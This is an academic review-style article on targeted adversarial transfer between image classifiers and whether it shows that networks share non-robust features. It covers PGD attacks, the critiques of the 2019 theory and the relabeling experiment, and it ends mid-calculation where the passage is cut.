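# Targeted adversarial transfer as evidence that neural networks share non-robust features

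## What are targeted transfer and non-robust features?

In targeted adversarial transfer, an attacker makes a small change to an image so that one neural network assigns it to a chosen wrong class, and a second, separately trained network then assigns the changed image to the same class. People usually cannot see the change. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that an image altered to fool one network often fools others too, even when the networks differ in design and training data. The cause is in dispute. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that ordinary image collections contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that people cannot see and a tiny change can overwrite. On this account, networks trained on such images come to rely on similar patterns, so a change that overwrites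 them for one network also overwrites them for another.

### Adversarial examples and targeted attacks

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a class such as "dog" or "plane". A neural network does this by computing a score for each class, converting the scores to probabilities and returning the most probable class. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

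In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note that random noise fools most trained networks only when its variance is very large, but that for virtually any correctly classified image, some specific small change alters the prediction. An image with such a change is called an adversarial example. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the maximum size of the change, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to about 3% of its range. Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is less than 1% per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image.

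In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong class t, the target class, and looks for the permitted image x′ that the network most readily assigns to t:

minimise L(x′, t) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image and L is the network's loss when t is treated as the correct label. Unlike training, which adjusts the network's weights, the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

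The standard way to solve this approximately is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss changes. PGD moves the image a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls it back to the nearest permitted image if the step has gone over budget, and repeats. With an L∞ budget one step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ, t))]

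where α is the step size and Π is the pull back into the budget. With an L2 budget the step uses the gradient rescaled to a fixed length. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the version that raises the loss on the true class and so looks for any error at all. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is their reason for thinking that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

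### One image shown to two networks

Suppose networks A and B have both learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes, starting from different random weights. An attacker alters a photograph of a dog by running PGD on A with "plane" as the target class until A outputs "plane". The attacker then shows the altered photograph to B. The attack uses no information about B's weights. A is the source model and B is the receiving model.

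If B also outputs "plane", the attack has achieved targeted transfer. If B outputs "cat", the attack has caused an error but not the chosen one, so the transfer is untargeted. If B still outputs "dog", the attack has not transferred. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) also requires B's output to differ from its output on the unaltered photograph. Otherwise, the attack would count as a success even if B had already classified the unaltered dog as a plane.

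Targeted transfer is harder to achieve than untargeted transfer. A receiving model whose errors were spread randomly across the nine wrong classes would output "plane" about one time in nine, and with a thousand classes a match would be rare. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported the first extensive comparison on large models and a large dataset. Untargeted examples transferred readily, but targeted examples made with existing methods seldom transferred with their target class. A high success rate required new attacks computed on several networks together.

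### The formal definitions

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a two-class problem, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a real number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so that values are comparable between features.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ. E stands for the average over the data distribution, so the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
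- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum runs over every permitted change δ and the worst δ may differ from image to image.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful and no γ ≥ 0 satisfies the second condition. The worst permitted changes then push the average below zero, and the feature points to the wrong class.

An example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows the difference between robust and non-robust features. Suppose each input has 10,001 numbers. The first, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other 10,000 is random, with variance one and a mean of 0.03 times the label. Any one of these predicts the label about 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time because averaging cancels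 most of the noise and preserves the mean.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) calculates the usefulness under attack of linear features like these as their ordinary usefulness minus ε times a sensitivity that depends on the norm. Applying this formula to the two features, after rescaling, gives these values.

| Feature | No attack | L∞, ε = 0.01 | L∞, ε = 0.06 | L2, ε = 1 |
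|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| Average of the other 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.63 | −0.95 | 0.63 |

At an L∞ budget of 0.06, the first feature is robust and the average is non-robust. The attacker moves each of the 10,000 numbers by 0.06 in the direction opposite the label, which shifts the average from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. Each number moves by much less than its random variation.

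*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) extends the definitions to more than two classes by giving a feature one output per class and averaging the output for the true class. Ilyas and colleagues treat the outputs of a deep network's penultimate layer as the features it uses, since the last layer only takes weighted sums of them.

### Standard and adversarial training

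Standard training minimises the average loss on unaltered images and produces a standard model. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that adds up weighted features and returns the sign of the sum. For the simplest loss, the average of minus y times that sum, raising the weight on a feature lowers the loss at a rate equal to E[y·f(x)], the feature's usefulness. This rate doesn't depend on robustness, so a dog's ears and a faint texture that no one can see are equally useful if they predict "dog" equally well. In the numerical case, a classifier that uses only x₁ reaches only 95% accuracy, and can do better only by using the fragile numbers. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear method does use them. With a slightly stronger lean, 0.04 for 10,000 numbers, its accuracy is above 99% on unaltered inputs and below 1% against an L∞ attacker whose budget is twice the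 lean.

Adversarial training minimises E[max L(x + δ, y)] instead, where the maximum runs over the permitted changes. In each round, PGD finds the change that most raises the loss on each training image, and the network then trains on the altered image with its correct label. A feature that the attacker can reverse now adds to the loss, so training shrinks its weight. The resulting network is called a robust model. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues report that a standard model correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered test images and none under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, while a robust model managed 90.8% and 70.9%. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on one dataset, PathMNIST, from 88.6% to 76.1%. Across their five datasets, the robust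 models kept between 57% and 74% under attack, while standard models kept almost nothing. The feature account predicts lower accuracy on unaltered images if adversarial training discards useful signals. The drop is weak evidence on its own, because Mądry and colleagues found that robust models also need considerably more capacity, and a network too small for the harder task would lose accuracy as well.

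### Budget, norm and human eyesight

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the budget and the norm. In the table, the average is robust at an L∞ budget of 0.01 and non-robust at 0.06. Under an L2 budget of 1, x₁ is non-robust because the attacker can use the whole budget to overturn it, while the average is robust because a change spread evenly over 10,000 numbers can alter each by only 0.01. Budgets in the literature vary widely. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 at 2.5, five times the figure that Ilyas and colleagues used, so a feature that is robust in one paper may be non-robust in the other. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also point out that training a network against one norm does not necessarily protect it against another.

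A change is imperceptible if people can't notice it, and the formula only approximates this. Mądry and colleagues chose the permitted set to capture perceptual similarity between images and left fuller notions of similarity to later research. The approximation clearly fails in some cases. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but changes pixel values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations and translations among the alternatives and regard the right choice as specific to each domain. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who proposed the 2019 theory, agree that norm-bounded changes are a very small part of what a network ought to withstand. Their paper proposing the theory describes the standard of robustness as "a human-selected notion of similarity", which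 a standard model has no access to during training.

A feature's usefulness also depends on the data distribution. Mouton and colleagues tested the PathMNIST networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of the test images. The standard model's accuracy fell to 24.9% and the robust model's to 45.8%, although the standard model had been more accurate on clean images. The researchers attribute the standard model's steeper fall to non-robust features.

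### Are the definitions too permissive?

Nakkiran and Goh both criticized the theory's definition of a non-robust feature in comments published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, he argues, every data distribution has non-robust features under it, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The definition allows any function to be a feature, so the counterpart can equal the robust feature on every image that can occur and have the opposite sign on slightly altered images that never occur.

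Nakkiran wants a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, and he offers a test case. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the images are mislabeled. A simple linear rule separates black from white even when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9, so nothing in the images themselves is fragile. Yet a network trained until it fits 99.9% of its 10,000 examples changes its answer on almost every test image when an attacker alters the pixels by 0.01. Nakkiran attributes this to overfitting on the wrong labels. Under the formal definition, though, the network's output counts as a useful non-robust feature as long as it correlates with the label.

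Goh's objection is narrower. He mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and the result meets the definition of useful and non-robust. To extend the numerical example, let g be the rescaled average of another 10,000 numbers that are pure noise. Its usefulness is zero, and an L∞ change of 0.06 moves it by 6. The mixture (x₁ + g)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it from x₁. Under attack, its usefulness is −3.65, almost all of it from g. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though no fragile pattern in the data predicts anything.

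Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework allows such mixtures. Their reply to Goh rests on the relabeling experiment, in which a new network is trained only on adversarial examples labeled with their target classes, then tested on ordinary images. In one version, the target is always the next class on the list, so images of dogs are perturbed toward "frog" and labeled "frog". If the source model relied on Goh's mixture, the attack would reverse only the useless part, and the robust part would still indicate a dog. A new network would then learn to associate dog-like signals with the label "frog" and would misclassify ordinary dogs. But the networks in the experiment classified ordinary images correctly well above chance, so such mixtures cannot account for the result. Goh grants that the experiment separates the two cases, and he describes finding a definition that does so as an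 open problem.

The reply answers Goh, but it relies on the experiment to do what the definition was meant to do. It does not answer Nakkiran's charge of vacuity. In their response to him, Engstrom and colleagues discuss his experiments, including an attack whose adversarial examples do not transfer, but they do not address that charge.

Several later papers restrict what may count as a feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) count only the outputs of units just before a network's final layer, which excludes Nakkiran's artificial twins unless some network has learned them. Crawford and colleagues require a feature to belong to the data, and they classify adversarial examples that exploit no such feature as bugs of a particular network. They tell the two apart by comparing how four other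 networks of the same design respond to an image before and after the attack. A large shift suggests that the attack altered a feature of the data, and almost no shift suggests a bug. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizable share at small perturbation budgets, and features dominated at larger ones. Because the test uses agreement between networks to identify data features, its results cannot serve as independent proof that transfer comes from shared features.

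Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object to calling non-robust features "useful". The original definition measures usefulness only for supervised learning, which trains on labeled images. They require a feature to support good classification after several kinds of training, three of which use no labels, and they score it by its worst result relative to unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.79 and non-robust features 0.31. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This seriously limits any claim that such features capture what an image contains, but it matters less for transfer between supervised classifiers. Both networks learned from labels, so a shortcut they both use would be enough for transfer.

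## Why would targeted transfer suggest that networks share features?

If an attacker uses only network A to alter a dog photograph, and both network A and network B then output "plane", the two networks give the same wrong answer. The argument that they share a feature has five steps, where t is the target class.

1. A small perturbation computed on A changes A's answer to t.
2. B, a separately trained network, also answers t when it receives the altered image.
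3. Neither chance nor general damage to the image explains why B answers t rather than some other wrong class.
4. The perturbation therefore contains a pattern that raises the score for t in both networks.
5. Both networks learned from labeled images, so the pattern probably predicts t in ordinary images.

The first two steps are observations. Step 3 matters most, because B will sometimes output t for reasons unrelated to the attacker's choice, and only agreement above that level needs a shared pattern to explain it. Step 4 follows almost directly from step 3. If B's output depends on which class the attacker picked, the perturbation must be the cause, since nothing else in the image changed.

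Step 5 does not follow from transfer alone. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish between sensitivity to a pattern and reliance on a pattern that helps to classify new images. They describe a classifier that gives a large weight to a feature unrelated to the class in ordinary images, so an attacker can change its answer by changing that feature slightly. If A and B both gave the same useless feature a large weight, an attack on A would also work on B, with the same target class.

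Step 5 is still plausible because two networks can come to link the same pattern with the same class only through the labeled images. Before training, the weights are random and the class names are interchangeable, so nothing in a network's design ties a pattern to "plane" rather than "frog". But networks can also learn useless links from those images. Networks trained on the same photographs may both pick up a coincidence, such as a speckle that happens to be common in that collection's planes but not in other planes. They may also extrapolate in the same way. Suppose both learn that smooth blue areas indicate a plane, and both respond even more strongly to a blue flicker that no camera produces. The flicker would transfer as a sign of "plane" without predicting anything. Training A and B on separate photographs rules out the coincidence but not the extrapolation.

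### Why untargeted transfer is weaker evidence

Any perturbation that pushes the image across a nearby decision boundary changes B's answer, which is enough for untargeted transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how far such boundaries lie from images and from each other on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. In the direction of an attack, the source network's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The attack's perturbations had a length of 5, so they went well past both. In random directions, and in the direction of a real digit of another class, the two boundaries were also closer to each other than to the image for most pairs of models. Networks with boundaries this similar will tend to misclassify the same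 images when the perturbation is large enough, whatever its pattern.

A perturbation can also cause an error by weakening the evidence for "dog" without adding evidence for any other class. B then outputs whichever class comes second. The networks may well share a pattern in this case, but that pattern is evidence for "dog", and we can't tell from the error whether they also share one for "plane".

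Random noise is too weak to explain even untargeted transfer. In MNIST experiments reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), perturbations computed on one small network gave another an error rate of 20.3%, while random noise about one and a half times as large caused no errors in the second network. But noise is a weak test of the damage hypothesis because it is spread over every direction. A structured disturbance of the same size could do more harm while still carrying no information about a particular class.

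With only two classes, targeted and untargeted transfer are the same. If the classes are 3 and 7, pushing a 3 away from "3" is the same as pushing it toward "7", so every error matches the target class. Several experiments and most of the theory in this field, including the formal definitions of robust and non-robust features, use two classes for simplicity. Their transfer results are therefore no stronger evidence than untargeted transfer, even when the attacker names a target class.

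### Chance and the receiving model's usual confusions

If B makes an error that is equally likely to fall in any wrong class, the error matches the target class with probability 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. This is 100% for two classes, about 11% for ten and 0.1% for a thousand. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), targeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.03 reached their target class on the receiving model more than 30% of the time. A model that guessed among all ten classes, including the correct one, would match the target about 10% of the time. On a test of 1,000 images, guessing would produce about 100 matches, give or take ten or so, and could not plausibly produce 300.

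The same experiment also suggests a limit to what the networks share, because they agreed on the top class much more often than on the ranking below it. When the attacker also specified the second most probable class, the third, and so on, the attack still worked on the source model more than 95% of the time, but its success on the receiving model fell to near chance.

But networks make some errors much more often than others. They mistake cats for dogs far more often than for planes, so a cat perturbed toward "dog" may be classified as a dog for reasons unrelated to the perturbation's content. Some networks also have default answers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, and 49.7% of its confident answers were "frog" and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". An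 attacker who aimed at "frog" could seem to succeed against such a network just by making the image hard to recognize.

The problem is worse on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection usually divided into a thousand classes, many of them closely related. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that a large portion of transferred adversarial examples land in one of the five classes the model ranked highest for the unaltered image. If B's errors fell evenly among the four runners-up, a target class chosen from those four would match 25% of the time by chance, about 250 times the rate if errors were spread evenly over all the incorrect classes.

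The proper baseline is therefore the receiving model's confusion rate for each pair of classes. This rate, q(t | y), is the share of B's errors on perturbed images of class y that fall in class t when the perturbation was not aimed at t. If q(dog | cat) is 50% and q(plane | cat) is 2%, a 30% match rate is below the baseline for cats perturbed toward "dog" but fifteen times the baseline for cats perturbed toward "plane".

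Drawing the target class at random removes much of this problem from the average. For any true class y, the shares q(t | y) add up to 1 over the K − 1 wrong classes. If the attacker picks t uniformly and B's errors do not depend on the choice, the expected match rate is

(1/(K − 1)) · Σ q(t | y) = 1/(K − 1)

however lopsided B's confusions are. The 11% figure is thus right for an average over random target classes, but it can be badly wrong for a single pair or for a fixed rule such as "always the next class on the list". It is also too low if the attack on A succeeds mainly for easy pairs and the researcher counts only those successes. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) defines the targeted transfer rate in this way, as the share of examples successful on the source model that also succeed on the receiving model. The correction is small when nearly every attack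 succeeds on the source.

Average success rates also hide large differences between pairs of original and target classes. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) notes that results fluctuate when target classes are random, since a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021), the source model had no "snake" class, so the attacker aimed at "lizard" instead. Receiving models classified the result as a snake 84% of the time when the original image showed a monkey, but 32% when it showed clothing. The ranking of original classes by success rate changed with the target class, so no single correction would fit every pair.

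The attacker can control for confusion rates without estimating them separately. They perturb the same cat image twice within the same budget, once toward "dog" and once toward "plane", and record how often B outputs "dog" in each case. Both versions are damaged by a similar amount, and the original image's resemblance to dogs is the same for both. If B outputs "dog" more often when the perturbation targets "dog", that is evidence that B responds to what the perturbation contains.

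### Four explanations and their predictions

Several explanations could account for agreement above the confusion baseline. The table compares four of them by what each predicts for transfer and for the relabeling experiment.

| Hypothesis | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer | Relabeling experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared predictive features that are non-robust | Yes | Above the confusion baseline | Above chance, with random or next-class targets |
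| Shared training biases without predictive content | Yes | Above the baseline, if the networks share the biases | No better than chance |
| General image damage | Yes | At the baseline | No better than chance |
| Faint but robust target-class content | Yes | Above the baseline | Above chance with random targets, below chance with next-class targets |

All four hypotheses predict untargeted transfer, so observing it barely helps distinguish them. Targeted transfer above the baseline is evidence that general damage is not the whole explanation. But it doesn't show whether the networks share predictive features or biases, because a useless pattern that both networks link to "plane" transfers just as well as a useful one. Evidence that two networks respond alike has the same limitation. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies alignment between the two models' gradients as one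 factor in transfer, but either predictive features or shared biases could cause that alignment.

Some evidence suggests that transfer depends partly on how networks are trained. Li and colleagues report that adversarial examples made for networks trained on one kind of objective, such as predicting labels, transfer poorly to networks trained on another, such as filling in missing parts of images. If the perturbations carried patterns that any network would learn from photographs, they should transfer more widely. The patterns could still be useful, though, since supervised training may favour patterns that do predict labels.

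Under the hypothesis of faint but robust content, the new network learns from small changes to robust features. A perturbation within the budget cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can move the feature slightly. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a budget that can move it by 0.1. A perturbation toward "cat" moves a dog from −1 to −0.9, which is still clearly a dog. If the attacker chooses each target label at random between the two classes, images labeled "cat" will on average score slightly higher than those labeled "dog", and a new network could learn the correct rule from this difference. If the attacker always swaps the labels, every image labeled "cat" is a dog scoring −0.9, and the new network would learn the rule backwards. The next-class version of the relabeling experiment extends this check to ten classes, and its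 above-chance accuracy favours the first row of the table.

Robust features contribute to transfer in some settings. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that adversarial examples computed on robust models fool standard models with other architectures more effectively than those computed on standard models. A targeted attack from a robust source may therefore succeed because it adds faint traces of the target class that a person could in principle recognize.

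If perturbations made with standard source models worked mainly by adding robust content, robust receiving models should respond to that content too. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks on ImageNet fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the receiving model was a robust network from 2020. Using robust source models instead raised success against robust receiving models by an average of 6.49 percentage points. Both results fit the view that standard and robust networks rely on partly different features. This is only a partial test, because adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes of any kind, and the success rate counted any changed answer as a success.

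Success rates for individual classes support the same conclusion. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computed targeted attacks with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and tested them on classifiers for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Against one classifier, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time with "bicycle" as the target class and 14.6% with "road". The paper attributes the low rates to networks identifying some classes by robust features, such as colour, which are hard to reproduce with a small perturbation. If this is correct, robust features hinder such attacks more than they help. The comparison does not measure which features the classifiers use to identify roads.

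### From shared errors to shared features

The first evidence for transfer was untargeted. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network output a chosen label, but when they tested the altered images on other networks, they counted any error. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Perturbations computed on the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size and 2.1% for unaltered images. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. The networks shared no training images, so coincidences in a shared training set could not explain the errors. The researchers concluded that networks have blind spots connected to the data distribution "in a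 non-obvious way".

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks agree on the wrong class because all neural networks trained by current methods resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixel values, and it learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so an attack on one network would push others toward the same class. In their test, when a linear classifier and a deep network both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. A much less linear network matched the deep network 54.3% of the time. Both figures far exceed the 11% expected by chance, but the attack was untargeted, so the deep network would often choose the class that the image already resembled, such as "9" for a sloppy 4. A second network could make the same error because of that resemblance alone.

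This linear account is partly an early version of the shared-feature account, since a linear classifier's weights reflect which pixels predict the label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites evidence that, contrary to the linear account, networks trained on ImageNet do not have similar weights, and suggests that such similarity may occur only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. This evidence does not rule out the shared-feature account, because networks with different weights can still respond to the same patterns.

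Tramèr and colleagues asked how many independent directions lead to transferable errors. The source model's loss rises fastest along its gradient, but some directions that raise it more slowly still cause an error within the perturbation budget. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each raise the loss at no less than a fraction α of the fastest rate. With α = 0.2, the maximum is 25. The limit holds because the squares of the gradient's components along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length.

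With two fully connected networks on MNIST, the researchers found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the source model, of which 24.87 also fooled the receiving model. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the receiving model 89%. With two convolutional networks, the type more often used for images, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the source and only 2.24 transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the receiving model 63% of the time. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples fill connected regions, called adversarial subspaces, and that transfer occurs where the regions of two models overlap.

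The overlap shows where transfer happens but doesn't explain why two models should have the same vulnerable directions. Two further experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, both on telling 3s from 7s, are relevant to this question. In one, they shifted each image toward the average image of the other class, a direction that depends only on the data. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The difference between the class averages is predictive by construction, and all three models were vulnerable to shifts along it.

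In the other experiment, they added a signal to two central pixels, giving them opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. A linear model cannot use this signal, because neither pixel predicts the class by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and classify perfectly. Before the change, attacks had transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other. A useful, fragile pattern in the data therefore allows transfer only if both models use it.

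In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues combined these ideas, proposing that the directions may overlap because they correspond to non-robust features that different models use in a similar way. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* credits Tramèr and colleagues with the underlying point that transfer is associated with learning features that are not robust to changes in the input.

The subspace measurements alone are weak support for the 2019 theory because the attacks were untargeted and the budget was large. An L2 change of 5, spread evenly over an MNIST image, averages about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving an image a distance of about 4 toward the nearest real digit of another class was enough to change the answer of one of the models, logistic regression. The budget therefore left room to add visible parts of another digit, and the class-average shift, at a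 budget of 4, did leave a faint "ghost" digit in some images. Djilani and colleagues object more broadly that researchers demonstrated both the subspace and the non-robust-feature theories with simple attacks, very large budgets and non-robust receiving models. The subspace overlap could reflect robust content or shared biases as easily as non-robust features, so the 2019 theory depends on separate evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class.

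## What does a network learn from relabeled adversarial examples alone?

In the relabeling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class in ordinary images. If the perturbations contained only quirks of the source model, a new network trained on the relabeled images should do no better than chance on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary images correctly in one version of the experiment and 43.7% in the other.

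### The procedure

1. Train the source model, a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, on ordinary images with their correct labels.
2. Pick a target class t for every training image. In the random-label set, D_rand, t is a uniform draw from all the classes. In the shifted-label set, D_det, t is the class after the true one, and the last class wraps around to the first.
3. Perturb the image toward t by running PGD on the source model for 100 steps, each with an L2 length of 0.1.
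4. Label the perturbed image t, and discard the original image and label.
5. Train a new network from random weights on these pairs, using standard training.
6. Test the new network on the clean test set.

The researchers used an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet groups about 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 3 spread evenly changes each pixel value by less than 1% of its range. On CIFAR-10, five steps are enough to use up the budget, so most of the 100 steps improve the direction of the change rather than increase its size.

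The new network receives only images with one label each, not the source model's weights or the probabilities it assigned. Whatever it learns about frogs must therefore come from what the images labeled "frog" have in common.

### What the two sets control for

Robust features survive the perturbation, but in D_rand they are of little use for predicting the label. Dog images are assigned each of the ten labels equally often, including "dog", so recognizing a dog gives no information about the label. Slight shifts in robust features can still link them weakly to the label, an effect known as robust-feature leakage.

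In D_det, robust features predict the training label very well, but that label is the wrong class for the image. Every image labeled "frog" shows a dog, and every image labeled "dog" shows a deer. The table shows how Ilyas and colleagues wanted each kind of feature to relate to the training label.

| Feature | Ordinary images | D_rand | D_det |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Indicates the label | Almost unrelated to the label | Indicates the class before the label |
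| Non-robust | Indicates the label | Indicates the label | Indicates the label |

A network that learned only robust features from D_det would score close to zero on the clean test set. To classify an ordinary dog correctly, a network must have learned non-robust features of dogs from perturbed deer, and those features must outweigh the dog's visible shape. The sets only approximate the table, because the researchers could not edit features directly and had to use a trained network to find them.

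### Accuracy on ordinary images

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 figures, because CIFAR-10's ten classes are the same size, while dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in Restricted ImageNet. Unless the researchers rebalanced the test images, accuracy on dogs makes up more than half of each Restricted ImageNet figure, and a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither relabeled set favors that answer, since all labels are equally common in D_rand and the most common label in D_det is the class after "dog".

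Networks trained on either relabeled set were less accurate than ordinarily trained networks, as one would expect when robust features are useless or misleading. Crawford and colleagues suggest that accuracy was also lower because clean test images differ from the perturbed training images, and because the perturbations may not use a wide enough variety of features.

A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is consistent with the second reason. They altered one image until the source model's penultimate layer gave nearly the same outputs as for a second image, then labeled the altered image with the second image's class. This copies all the features the source model uses, whereas a targeted attack only has to make one class more probable. The altered images still looked more like the first image, and a network trained on them reached 87.7% accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 test set. Crawford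 and colleagues repeated this experiment and got 81.5%. The comparison with D_rand is loose because the companion experiment did not limit the size of the perturbations.

### Controls

The accuracy might have come from the procedure itself, whatever the perturbations contained. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both sets with a robust model as the source. Small perturbations seldom change a robust model's answer, so these sets should contain little non-robust evidence for the target class. The researchers also tested the D_det networks on shifted test labels, where the correct answer is the class after the true one. A high score means that the network learned to classify dogs as frogs, for example.

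| Source model | D_rand, clean test set | D_det, clean test set | D_det, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The last two columns are the most informative. With a robust source, the new network mostly learned the robust rule, so it did worse than chance on correct labels and well on shifted ones. This shows that the robust rule was easy to learn from images labeled this way. With a standard source, the same rule also fitted the training labels, but the network followed it on only 16.2% of test images. It gave the true class 43.7% of the time and one of the other eight classes about 40%.

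The 25.2% accuracy for D_rand with a robust source is well above chance, so perturbations from robust models also contain something a new network can learn. One possible explanation is robust-feature leakage.

All these figures come from the last training step. Researchers usually decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set of images held out from the training set. Here, those images would be relabeled too, so a network could do well on them by using the same features that mislead it on ordinary images. Reporting the last step avoids using the test set to pick a favourable stopping point. It also lowers the robust-source figures, because those networks became less accurate on ordinary images as training went on. Part of the gap between the two source models may therefore reflect when training stopped.

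Ilyas and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings, so they might have picked settings that happened to suit the CIFAR-10 test set. To check for this, they also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had built to resemble the original. The D_rand network scored 55% and the D_det network 44%. Both scores were higher than the usual drop in accuracy for ordinary networks would predict.

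### An example with two features

A calculation with two features shows what determines the shifted-label score. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The robust feature x₁ has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the fragile feature x₂ has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05, with independent normal noise in each. The best linear rule weights each feature by the size of its mean divided by its variance. The weights are therefore (1, 40), and the rule classifies 98.7% of examples correctly.

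An attacker limited to an L2 perturbation of 0.2 changes almost only x₂, because the rule is forty times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. The optimal attack moves x₁ by a negligible 0.005. For an example with y = +1, the attack moves the mean of x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1, and we change the label to t = −1. In terms of the new label, x₁ has mean −t and x₂ has mean 0.1t.

The best linear rule for the relabeled data has weights of (−1, 40), so it has learned the robust feature backwards and the fragile feature correctly. On a clean example its average score is

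−1 · y + 40 · 0.1y = 3y

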